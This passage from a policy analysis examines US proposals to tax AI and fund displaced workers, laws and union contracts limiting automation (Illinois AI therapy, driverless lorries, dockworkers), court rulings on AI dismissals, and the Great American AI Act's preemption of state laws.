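Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September. It would create taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Roll Call did not report the rates, and Kelly's office did not immediately answer its question about how much the taxes would raise.

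The advertising tax has little to do with automation, but it would raise money from companies that are already profitable. An excess profits tax would raise nothing from an AI company that was still losing money, even if its customers were laying off workers.

The taxes would pay for the AI Horizon Fund, overseen by a council of AI experts that includes people from labour and higher education. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time, so spending could begin before the taxes came in or unemployment rose. The fund would support small businesses, raise unemployment benefits to 75% of pay, as Wyden's draft would, and pay people to do service work that leads to careers depending on human judgement or physical presence. If the fund spent the $30 billion only on unemployment benefits and bore their whole cost, it could pay about 1.9 million people $600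 a week for 26 weeks.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, and a former president of Microsoft. In it, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, says national service jobs could give young people the experience that entry-level jobs used to provide. This fits the payroll evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners. The bill had no cosponsors when Kelly introduced it.

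### Bores's AI dividend

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026 as part of his campaign for the US House, not as a bill. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores compares it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. Payments would start if any of three things happened: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, a squeeze on wages in the industries AI affects, or rapid AI-driven growth in productivity without matching growth in jobs.

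These triggers are meant to detect damage that an unemployment rate can miss, but they are hard to define. The labour force and real wages both shrank in the year to November 2026, so a loosely written trigger might already have gone off, with little sign that AI was the cause. Labour force participation also falls as a population ages. Limiting the trigger to people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of the effect of ageing, but it would miss the young workers who seem to have lost the most so far. Bores says the triggers would remove political discretion, but they can do so only if Congress agrees on the thresholds beforehand.

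The money would come from a "modest" token tax, from changes to the taxation of labour and capital, and from warrants in the leading AI companies. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and the government receives warrants to buy 100 million of them at $300. If the shares are at $250 when the warrants expire, the warrants are worthless. If the shares are at $500, the government makes $200 on each, or $20 billion in total. Bores wants warrants because they pay only if AI companies are wildly successful, which is when he expects people to need the dividend most.

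But if AI companies compete hard on price, their customers could replace millions of workers while the AI companies' own shares stay cheap. The plan would then have to rely mainly on the token tax.

Bores would spend the money on direct payments to Americans, on training and education, and on the government's capacity to oversee AI safety. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* reports that super PACs funded by AI billionaires spent heavily against his campaign.

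### A public fund that owns AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, S. 4825, on 18 June 2026. It would give the government a 50% stake in every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, AI hardware or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue new shares to the government. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, so a founder who had owned 20% would own 10%. If the company later issued more shares, for instance to pay staff, it would have to give the government an equal number.

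Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). It would pay out 5% of its average value each year, or $350 billion, about $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education and housing. Alaska has a similar fund, financed by oil revenue, that paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

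Many of these companies pay no dividends, though, so holding their shares may not give the fund cash to pay out. Asked what would happen if the companies continued to make no profit, Sanders said "We will see what happens" and pointed out that the public would not have paid for the shares. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell its holdings. LPE Project, a law and political economy site, argues that a fund this large could regularly sell some shares without losing its influence, or borrow against them. Either approach would work while share prices held up. If AI shares fell by a quarter and stayed there, the annual payment would fall to about $750.

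A thousand dollars would do little for a claims processor who had lost a job paying $78,000 a year. The fund would do more to address the concern that a few shareholders will take most of the gains from AI, because its value would rise with the value of their shares.

The bill would also give the government control. Seven commissioners, no more than four of them from one party, would vote the shares and choose company directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. This power could matter as much for catastrophic risk as for jobs, because these directors could vote to delay a dangerous model. But the government would then be regulating companies that it half owned and whose share prices determined the size of voters' cheques. The companies would probably argue in court that taking half their equity violates the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation.

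The idea has some support on the right. The Trump administration was already discussing smaller government stakes in AI companies when Sanders published the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

| | Casar | Kelly | Bores | Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it taxes | Tokens or AI revenue, whichever gives more | Digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Tokens, plus warrants and changes to taxes on labour and capital | Shares in AI companies |
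| Rate | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue | Not reported | "Modest" token tax | Half of all shares, once |
| What sets it in motion | Starts at once, and rises with unemployment | Starts at once | Participation, wages, or growth without jobs | Starts at once |
| Where the money goes | Public jobs | Benefits, training, service jobs, small businesses | Direct payments, training, AI oversight | Direct payments and public services |
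| Status | In committee | Introduced | Campaign plan | In committee |

All three bills will lapse in January.

### How a tax changes the decision to automate

Suppose a task takes $10 of AI use, and a tax adds $5. A firm that would otherwise pay a person $40 for the task still automates. It saves $25 instead of $30, and the government collects $5. A firm that would otherwise pay a person $12 would have automated without the tax, but with it the AI costs $15, so the firm keeps the worker and the government collects nothing.

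The tax therefore saves the jobs in which AI is only slightly cheaper than a person and raises money from the rest. Keeping the second firm's worker costs the economy $2, because it uses $12 of labour to do what a machine could do for $10. That $2 is wasted if the worker would soon have found another job at similar pay, but it is a cheap way to avoid the loss if the worker would have been unemployed for a year. The tax would most discourage what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which replace people without raising productivity much.

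The $5 tax in this example is a rate of 50%. Casar's 3% tax would add 30 cents, so it would change the decision only for firms whose workers cost between $10.00 and $10.30. At its starting rate, his bill would raise revenue but save very few jobs directly. Stopping the firm with the $40 worker from choosing AI would take a tax of more than 300%.

### What falling prices do to the tax

AI prices are falling so fast that the way a tax is calculated matters more than its initial size. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Suppose the task above needs a million tokens, and their price falls tenfold each year. A tax could be a fixed $5 per million tokens or 50% of what the firm spends:

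| Year | Cost of AI use | Total with a $5 tax per million tokens | Total with a 50% tax on spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $6.00 | $1.50 |
| 3 | $0.10 | $5.10 | $0.15 |

By the second year, the firm with the $12 worker automates under either tax. The fixed tax still protects any task that a person can do for less than about $5, but by the third year it is 50 times the price of the AI. The tax would stop many uses that replace nobody, such as a charity translating leaflets it could not afford to translate before. It would also fall hardest on small, cheap models, because their tokens would be taxed the same amount as those of the most capable model.

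The 50% tax never becomes prohibitive, but by the third year it protects almost no one and raises only 5 cents per task. Its revenue would hold steady only if firms used ten times as many tokens each year, and would double if they used twenty times as many. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists the objection that a fixed tax becomes confiscatory as prices fall, while revenue from a tax indexed to prices collapses. The second claim is too strong, because firms may respond to cheaper AI by using far more of it or by buying better models.

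Casar's tax is a percentage, so the amount owed rises and falls with spending. The same is true of a design in the research paper summarised in Paper Notes' *Token Taxes*. Cloud providers would collect a surcharge on customers' bills, with audits to catch AI companies that underreport their tokens.

### Whether tax law already favours machines

Bill Gates, who wants a tax on tokens and robots, says the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines", Osmonbekov reports. Casar makes the same argument about payroll tax. An employer pays 7.65% on top of most wages, so a $60,000 job costs $64,590 before benefits, and replacing the worker with $60,000 of AI saves $4,590 in tax. Casar's 3% tax on the AI would offset $1,800 of that saving, or about two-fifths.

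The best-known evidence is Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25% in the 2010s and equipment and software at about 10%, which fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. In their model, moving to the best mix of the two taxes would raise employment by about 4%. They mainly proposed lower taxes on labour and higher taxes on capital generally, with a special tax on automation as a fallback if Congress could not make those changes.

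Bores overstates part of the case when he says that companies can write off AI investments but pay extra tax for hiring workers. Companies can deduct wages too. The imbalance comes from payroll and income taxes on workers and from generous treatment of investment, such as immediate write-offs for long-lived equipment. His proposal to limit those write-offs when AI leads to less work would affect a company that buys robots or builds a data centre. It would have little effect on a call centre that rents AI by the token, because that is an ordinary running cost. It would also require the tax authorities to decide whether AI had caused the loss of work, which employers themselves struggle to determine.

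### The theory of a robot tax

Economists usually advise against taxing what businesses use to produce things. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971) that, under certain conditions, the government does better to let firms produce as much as possible and then tax what people earn or consume. Taxing inputs reduces the total output available to share.

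One of those conditions is that the government can tax different kinds of workers differently, and it usually can't. For example, it cannot give translators a lower income tax rate than plumbers on the same pay. If automation pushes down translators' wages, the government can help translators indirectly by taxing the machines, which can raise those wages again.

Economists have used this reasoning to estimate how high a robot tax should be. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that the government should tax robots only until today's routine workers, who are too old to change occupation, retire. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used evidence on how industrial robots affect wages to estimate an optimal tax of between 1% and 3.7%. They also found that the optimal rate may fall as automation spreads, whereas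 Casar's rate would rise if automation increased unemployment.

These results support a small, temporary tax, and Casar's starting rates are in that range. They don't support the 50% tax in the example above. But both studies drew on experience with industrial robots, which do a narrow set of tasks. Guerreiro and colleagues' tax ends because young people can train for work that robots don't do. If AI could do nearly everything, young people would also have little other work to move to, and the argument for ending the tax would be much weaker.

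In Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood apply the usual advice to AI. They would tax tokens only when consumers buy them, because a tax on business use would be passed along the supply chain and build up in the price. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot would owe the tax, but an insurer that uses the same model to process claims would not. The tax would raise money without slowing automation, so it would not satisfy Casar, who wants to slow it. He calls slower adoption by big companies "a feature as much as a bug" because it gives workers more time to adapt.

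### Who would pay, and who could avoid it

Casar wants AI providers to pay the tax instead of their customers, but customers may still bear the cost through higher prices. If providers compete closely and have thin profit margins, they will raise prices by about the amount of the tax. The firm with the $40 worker would readily pay the extra $5, and might pass some of it on to its own customers. A tax on excess profits is harder to pass on, and Sanders's share tax would fall mainly on the companies' existing owners, including pension funds and employees who hold shares. But after seeing the government take half of one company, investors might hesitate to finance another.

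Critics also say that an American tax on providers would favour foreign ones. Few companies would change supplier to avoid a 3% tax, but many would to avoid a 50% tax. Congress could reduce the problem by taxing American buyers instead, wherever the servers are, as states do when their residents buy goods out of state.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because there may be no sale. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company that runs such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. For example, an insurer that ran a free Chinese model on its own computers would have to estimate the value of the tokens it generated and admit that the model had replaced people. Employers have left the automation box on New York's layoff notices empty, which suggests that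 few would admit this.

How much the tax lowers productivity depends mostly on its rate and what it covers. A firm loses little by using a $12 worker instead of a $10 AI tool, but the firm and its potential customers lose more if it gives up on a new product because the tokens to develop it cost too much. Many economists would rather raise corporate taxes, which take a share of profit but leave a firm free to choose the cheapest way of working. Casar answers that a token tax works even if employers lay people off before AI companies make any profit.

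People also disagree about when to act. The Congressional Budget Office said in 2024 that AI could reduce tax revenue by displacing workers but could also create jobs that offset the loss. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* concludes that it is too early to rewrite the tax code for a change nobody can yet describe. But Bores argues that once a few companies have become very rich, Congress will find it much harder to take a share. A tax that starts low and rises when a measured trigger is met partly addresses both concerns, since it would cost little if the job losses never came.

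### What AI companies have proposed

Some AI companies and their leaders have suggested similar measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund that would make payments to every adult. Sanders's bill quotes a more recent OpenAI proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income" paid by the federal government. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in the May 2025 interview in which he predicted heavy job losses, suggested a token tax of perhaps 3% of revenue, the rate Casar later chose for AI revenue.

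Sanders also quotes Anthropic in favour of a sovereign wealth fund. Anthropic had gathered researchers to discuss policy responses to AI, and the Tax Foundation reports that Korinek and Lockwood were among those who proposed taxes. An idea the company publishes is therefore not always one it will lobby for. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has gone further and said his company is willing to pay a 10% tax on the tokens it uses.

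These proposals are much less specific than the bills, and a fund that pays out after AI has transformed the economy costs a company nothing today. Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the taxes and public ownership plans now before Congress, and neither responded.

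## Keeping people in jobs by law or by contract

A more direct way to deal with displacement is to limit the replacement of workers. Some laws reserve certain tasks for licensed people or require a human on board a vehicle. Some union contracts forbid automation or make employers pay for it. A few members of Congress want to stop companies from building the data centres that AI runs on.

Sponsors of these rules often say the rules protect the public as well as jobs, but the two aims call for different tests. A safety rule should end once a machine does the task at least as safely as a person. An employment rule should be judged by how much it costs for each job it keeps and how long workers need it, regardless of the machine's safety record.

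### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025. Under the General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect emotions. AI can draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, and can help with scheduling, billing and notes. Therapists need a client's written consent before using AI with a recorded or transcribed session. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

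The act's stated purpose is to protect consumers from unqualified providers. But *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025) quotes a statement about the law that mentions "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers".

One feature of the act fits the second aim better than the first. A developer cannot win an exemption by showing that its software works, although a drug company can win approval for a new medicine that way. Evidence that such software works has begun to appear. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults access to a therapy chatbot, and symptoms of depression fell much more in that group than in the other. The trial does not show that the chatbot matches a therapist, because the comparison group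 was on a waiting list and staff monitored the conversations. But a law meant only to ensure safety would give such a product some route to approval.

The act may not protect many jobs either. It exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, so a company with a general chatbot could argue that the chatbot can legally comfort users. The act does more to stop clinics from replacing therapists with AI than to stop clients from turning to a chatbot instead.

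Research on licensing in general suggests it benefits people who already have a licence. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed ones. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung found in 2019 that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27%. Where therapists are already scarce, reserving therapy for them is more likely to leave patients without help than to save a therapist's job.

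### A driver in the driverless lorry

The Teamsters, the main lorry drivers' union, have spent years trying to keep a human in every self-driving lorry. In 2023, California's legislature passed a bill to require a human in heavy self-driving vehicles for at least five years. Governor Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). He vetoed a nearly identical bill a year later, and wrote in his *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) that 35 jurisdictions had by then authorised tests of heavy driverless vehicles and that California was the only state that actively prohibited them.

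Governor Polis of Colorado has also vetoed two such bills. In 2025 he said the first could "undermine innovation of future technologies that could increase road safety", according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. The second passed the House 59 to 4 and the Senate 27 to 8, enough to override a veto, but the session ended before Polis vetoed it on 28 May 2026.

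That second bill shows how a sponsor can write an employment measure as a safety law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) would have required someone with a commercial driving licence to ride in the lorry, monitor it and intervene if necessary. The fine would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each offence, reaching $512,000 for the tenth. The rule would have expired in September 2031, after the state patrol reported on its effects on road safety. The bill did not require anyone to count the jobs it kept. With no driverless lorries in Colorado to study, the patrol would have had to rely on data from states that allowed them.

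Bloomberg Law's *Polis Vetoes Bill Restricting Self-Driving Trucks in Colorado* (2025) reports that the Teamsters argued for the earlier Colorado bill on both grounds. Neither side has good safety evidence. Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026) cites a federal estimate that human error or misbehaviour is a critical factor in more than 90% of crashes, but this doesn't show that software makes fewer mistakes than people. The Teamsters point to problems with Waymo's robotaxis and say that lorries are up to 16 times heavier. The extra weight makes a crash worse but is little evidence of how often crashes will happen.

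The foundation is right that the rule would work as a ban. Drivers' pay and benefits make up about two-fifths of the cost of running an American lorry, according to the American Transportation Research Institute, an industry body. A company that still had to employ a driver would gain little from the software, and its lorry might also have to stop when the driver reached the federal limit of 11 hours of driving.

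California, by contrast, announced in April that it was lifting its ban on heavy driverless vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company must complete 500,000 miles of tests with a safety driver and then 500,000 without one before it can apply to deploy its lorries commercially. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first developers to receive test permits, according to Lockridge's *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (2026).

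The California Teamsters sued the state over self-driving trucks in August. The Teamsters (2026) say the Department of Motor Vehicles avoided a full economic study by using a procedure meant for rules with less than $50 million in first-year costs or benefits. They say the department also claimed that the change would not eliminate any jobs. In the suit, the union argues that companies entering the state will invest hundreds of millions of dollars, Missoula Current reports. The union also says that around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs (Bonk 2026, *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*).

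Both job figures could be roughly right, for different years. Ten lorries each covering 500 miles a day would need 100 days to finish each stage of testing, so few drivers, if any, will lose work in the first year. The union's figure is based on software eventually replacing almost every driver. While running for governor, Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the rules, so the next administration may matter more than the court.

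### Firemen on diesel locomotives

American railways argued over this when diesels began replacing steam locomotives, because a diesel has no boiler for a fireman to tend. In 1937, the railways agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on most diesels anyway, partly as a second lookout. Many states also had "full-crew" laws that set a minimum number of people on a train.

By 1959 the companies wanted to end the arrangement. They claimed in bargaining that unnecessary jobs and work rules cost them about $500 million a year, or more than $5 billion in today's money, though firemen accounted for only part of that. A presidential commission concluded in 1962 that freight and yard diesels could run safely without firemen. Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration in 1963 to prevent a national strike.

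The arbitrators let the railways eliminate up to 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, on terms that depended on seniority. Firemen with at least ten years' service could stay until they retired or left. The railways could move those with two to ten years to comparable work, and the newest received severance pay. About 18,000 of the jobs disappeared in roughly two years. The union and the railways agreed in 1972 to phase out the rest as people left.

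Some of the state laws lasted longer. California's voters repealed theirs in 1964, but Arkansas kept its laws. In 1968 the Supreme Court refused to strike down the Arkansas laws because the evidence on safety conflicted and weighing it was the legislature's job.

The 1937 agreement therefore delayed the loss of these jobs by 26 to 35 years, long enough for many firemen to finish their careers. It was expensive, and it stayed in force because of the safety argument, even after an official inquiry had rejected that argument. The arbitrators' terms gave long-serving firemen much of the same protection while allowing the railways to stop hiring new ones.

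### Contracts that forbid automation or put a price on it

Unions can bargain openly for jobs, so their contracts rely less on safety arguments. The strongest American example is the contract for dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified the six-year contract in February 2025. The contract raises pay by about 62% and forbids fully automated terminals and equipment until it expires in September 2030. Employers can introduce semi-automated cranes only with agreed staffing, which includes extra workers.

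A different union on the West Coast has generally sold employers the right to automate. Under a 1960 agreement, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages, and in return could mechanise the docks. Since 2008, the union's contracts have let terminals automate fully.

Studies disagree about how automation affected jobs there. A 2022 study by Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, which the employers' association commissioned, found that paid hours at two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had risen 31.5% since 2015, more than at other terminals. The Economic Roundtable, a research group working with union funding, calculated that automation eliminated the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Both findings can be true, since a terminal that handles many more containers can need more hours in total but fewer for each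 container. But the Nacht study cannot show that automation brought the extra containers, because the pandemic produced a boom in imports. The case for automating ports is also weaker than employers suggest, since the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones.

In 2023 the Culinary Workers, a union representing Las Vegas hotel workers, won severance of $2,000 per year of service for workers who lose their jobs to technology. An employer who replaces a housekeeper after ten years owes $20,000. That may deter a marginal investment, though not a profitable one.

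Contracts in film and the media mostly regulate how employers use AI. Under the Writers Guild's 2023 agreement with the studios, which ran until May 2026, AI could not count as a writer, so a studio could not use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios also could not require writers to use AI. A 2025 contract for video game performers requires companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them. None of these clauses sets a minimum number of jobs.

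Clauses like these can be enforced. The news site Politico had agreed to give its journalists' union 60 days' notice before introducing AI that would materially affect their work. It then published AI-written summaries of live political events and launched an AI report tool without that notice. An arbitrator ruled in late 2025 that the company had broken the contract.

The main limit of union contracts is that they cover few workers. Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and few of those are in the office jobs most exposed to AI.

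### Pausing data centres

Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping the construction of AI data centres. Sanders's office published the plan on 25 March 2026 in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, and Ocasio-Cortez's office followed in June with *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Sanders also wants the public to own half of the large AI companies.

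The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt the building or upgrading of any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and of sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI. The pause would last until Congress passed laws that required government approval of AI products before release and set policies to prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills, had the consent of nearby communities and created union jobs. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

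No law can guarantee that AI displaces nobody, so the condition on jobs looks impossible to meet. In practice, Congress would decide whether to end the pause, because the pause ends only when a law expressly ends it, and the conditions could not stop a later Congress from repealing the act.

The pause would protect jobs by making computing power scarce and AI therefore more expensive. It resembles a tax on AI, except that the extra money would go to the companies that already own data centres, which are largely the ones Sanders wants to restrain. Existing sites could keep running, and AI is getting cheaper so fast, partly through better software, that the protection might not last. Electricians and builders on the halted sites would be the first to lose work.

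The bill has not left committee and will lapse in January. In July, Governor Hochul of New York imposed a narrower pause of up to a year on new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The stated aim was to protect the environment and the energy grid, not jobs. Lawmakers in 14 states have introduced restrictions, and Maine's legislature approved a pause that its governor vetoed, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

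Congress seems more interested in who pays for data centres' power. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance an infrastructure bill that would, among other things, require AI companies and data centre developers to pay for the power and grid improvements they need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*).

### Courts in China and Europe

Chinese employers, unlike most American ones, need a legal ground to dismiss someone, and several have argued that AI gives them one. China's Labour Contract Law allows dismissal after a "major change in the objective circumstances" that makes a contract impossible to perform.

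The best-documented case concerns a quality supervisor named Zhou, who checked the output of AI models for a company in Hangzhou. When models took over the task, the company offered Zhou a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. An intermediate court ruled the dismissal unlawful, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The court found that a major change means something like a relocation or merger, and that a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer. In an earlier case, a Beijing arbitration panel reasoned that adopting AI was the company's own choice, so it could not pass the risk to its staff.

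A court in Guangzhou ordered a technology company to pay a graphic designer named Wei 35,000 yuan (about $5,200) on top of the 41,000 it had already paid. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that the judge said employers should offer other work or training first. Wei did not get the job back, so the rulings work more like the Las Vegas contract than like a ban. A company that expects to save several years' salary might well pay. Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell University, says the Chinese state lacks the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so.

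European courts apply ordinary dismissal law to these cases, and the results vary with the facts. In 2019, a court in Las Palmas, Spain, ruled that an employer had unfairly dismissed an office worker after a software robot took over the worker's invoicing. In November 2025, a Rome court upheld a graphic designer's dismissal because the employer was in financial difficulty and AI was only part of a wider reorganisation.

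### What it costs to keep a job

Suppose employing a lorry driver costs $100,000 a year, of which $75,000 is pay, and software could do the work for $60,000. A rule requiring a human driver would then cost $40,000 a year, which shippers and eventually shoppers would pay. If the driver could otherwise find a job at 25% less pay, a typical loss for long-serving workers, the government could make up the difference for $18,750 a year. If there were no other job, the driver would lose all $75,000, and the rule would be the cheaper way to protect that income. The case for such rules depends heavily on how many other jobs exist, and it is stronger if AI displaces people in many occupations at once.

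Limits also give workers time and bargaining power. The West Coast dockworkers could sell their consent to mechanisation only because employers needed it. A third argument for limits is that people provide better service, but this needs checking in each case. California has required hospitals to employ a minimum number of nurses per patient since 2004. Andrew Cook and colleagues found in 2012 that the rule increased staffing where it had been too low, but patients' outcomes did not improve more there than elsewhere.

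Work can also move to places that the law or contract doesn't cover. Shippers can send containers through another coast's ports, and a studio can commission animation abroad. If one state requires human drivers, lorries could carry them there and drive themselves in neighbouring states, which would preserve some jobs but only on that stretch of road.

The most serious weakness of these rules is that they mainly protect people who already have jobs, while the clearest decline so far is in the hiring of beginners. The firemen's settlement protected the longest-serving men and closed the occupation to new ones. A ban on dismissals does not help a graduate who cannot find a job, and it may make employers more cautious about hiring. David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler found in 2007 that when American state courts made it easier to sue over wrongful dismissal, firms hired and dismissed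 fewer people. A rule requiring employers to keep training beginners would address the decline in their hiring more directly, but none of the laws and contracts described here includes one.

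## One package or separate bills

Most proposals on surveillance and jobs address a single problem. Some politicians would rather combine them with catastrophic-risk measures in one plan, so that people who care about one issue will support the others. The most ambitious attempt in Congress lasted seven weeks before its sponsors split it up.

### Alex Bores's platform

Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for an open US House seat in 2026 on an eight-point AI platform. According to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan*, the platform's topics included children's safety, data privacy, deepfakes, data centres, jobs and frontier models. On jobs, Bores wanted tax incentives for training, the AI dividend, and company reports on AI-related changes. On frontier models, the plan called for independent safety tests and mandatory reporting of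 cybersecurity incidents.

The proposals addressed surveillance mainly through a national data privacy law. Such a law could reduce the phone location data that brokers sell to agencies, but would not by itself require the FBI to get a warrant. Congress has also failed to pass one for more than a decade. This does little harm to a campaign platform, because nobody votes on the whole list at once, but in a single bill the item that is hardest to pass can hold up the rest.

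Bores's frontier safety law drew opposition from Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. The committee had raised more than $125 million and spent $1 million on one advertisement against Bores. The advertisement called him a hypocrite for wanting limits on AI after working at Palantir, a data analysis company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores said he had left because of the immigration work. The committee attacked the sponsor of a catastrophic-risk law over surveillance, presumably because it expected voters to care more about surveillance than about catastrophic risk.

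On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. The result is weak evidence of how voters rank AI issues, because several well-known candidates were competing for the seat and nobody can separate the effect of the advertisements from other factors.

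### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. They argued that an AI law would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft's frontier rules borrow heavily from California's SB 53 but go further. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists fines of up to $1 million a day and a new kind of licensed private auditor. These auditors would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough and whether it followed its own plan. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which currently gets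 $15 million.

The part on jobs adopts the PREPARE Act's layoff notices and employment forecasts, and adds a voluntary reporting scheme like Warner and Budd's. It also requires a study of an assistance programme for displaced workers and a report on options such as changes to unemployment insurance. The draft would give Congress more information about displacement but would not provide payments to workers who lose their jobs.

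The bill has no section on surveillance or privacy. The closest provisions are a study of whether the government pressures AI companies to limit what people can say, and a list of subjects for research prizes that includes border security. Those prizes could fund surveillance technology. One likely reason for the gap is that the judiciary and intelligence committees control most surveillance law, while the sponsors wrote the bill for the committees that handle commerce and science.

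### Which state laws the draft would override

The draft would stop states from "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years in exchange for the federal rules. Congress had already rejected broader versions. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws, as the Center for American Progress recounts. A second attempt failed that December, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

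The sponsors say their version is narrow. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the laws the draft would replace, which are SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data, and part of a California law on watermarks. States could keep their laws on the use of AI, workplace protection and consumer privacy. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) also interprets the draft as leaving states in charge of how employers use AI.

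In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) thinks courts would read the draft more broadly. The draft defines development to include choosing training goals, training, fine-tuning and testing a model before release. Bullock expects judges to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, and the justices treated the ban as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. By the same reasoning, a state law on using AI might fail if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

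| State law | Sponsors' reading | Bullock's test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Replaced by federal rules | Replaced by federal rules |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, on notices and disclosures | Kept, as a rule on use | Almost certainly overridden |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Kept | Some overridden |
| California's SB 947, on dismissal by software | Kept | Probably kept |
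| Limits on police use of plate readers and face recognition | Kept | Probably kept |

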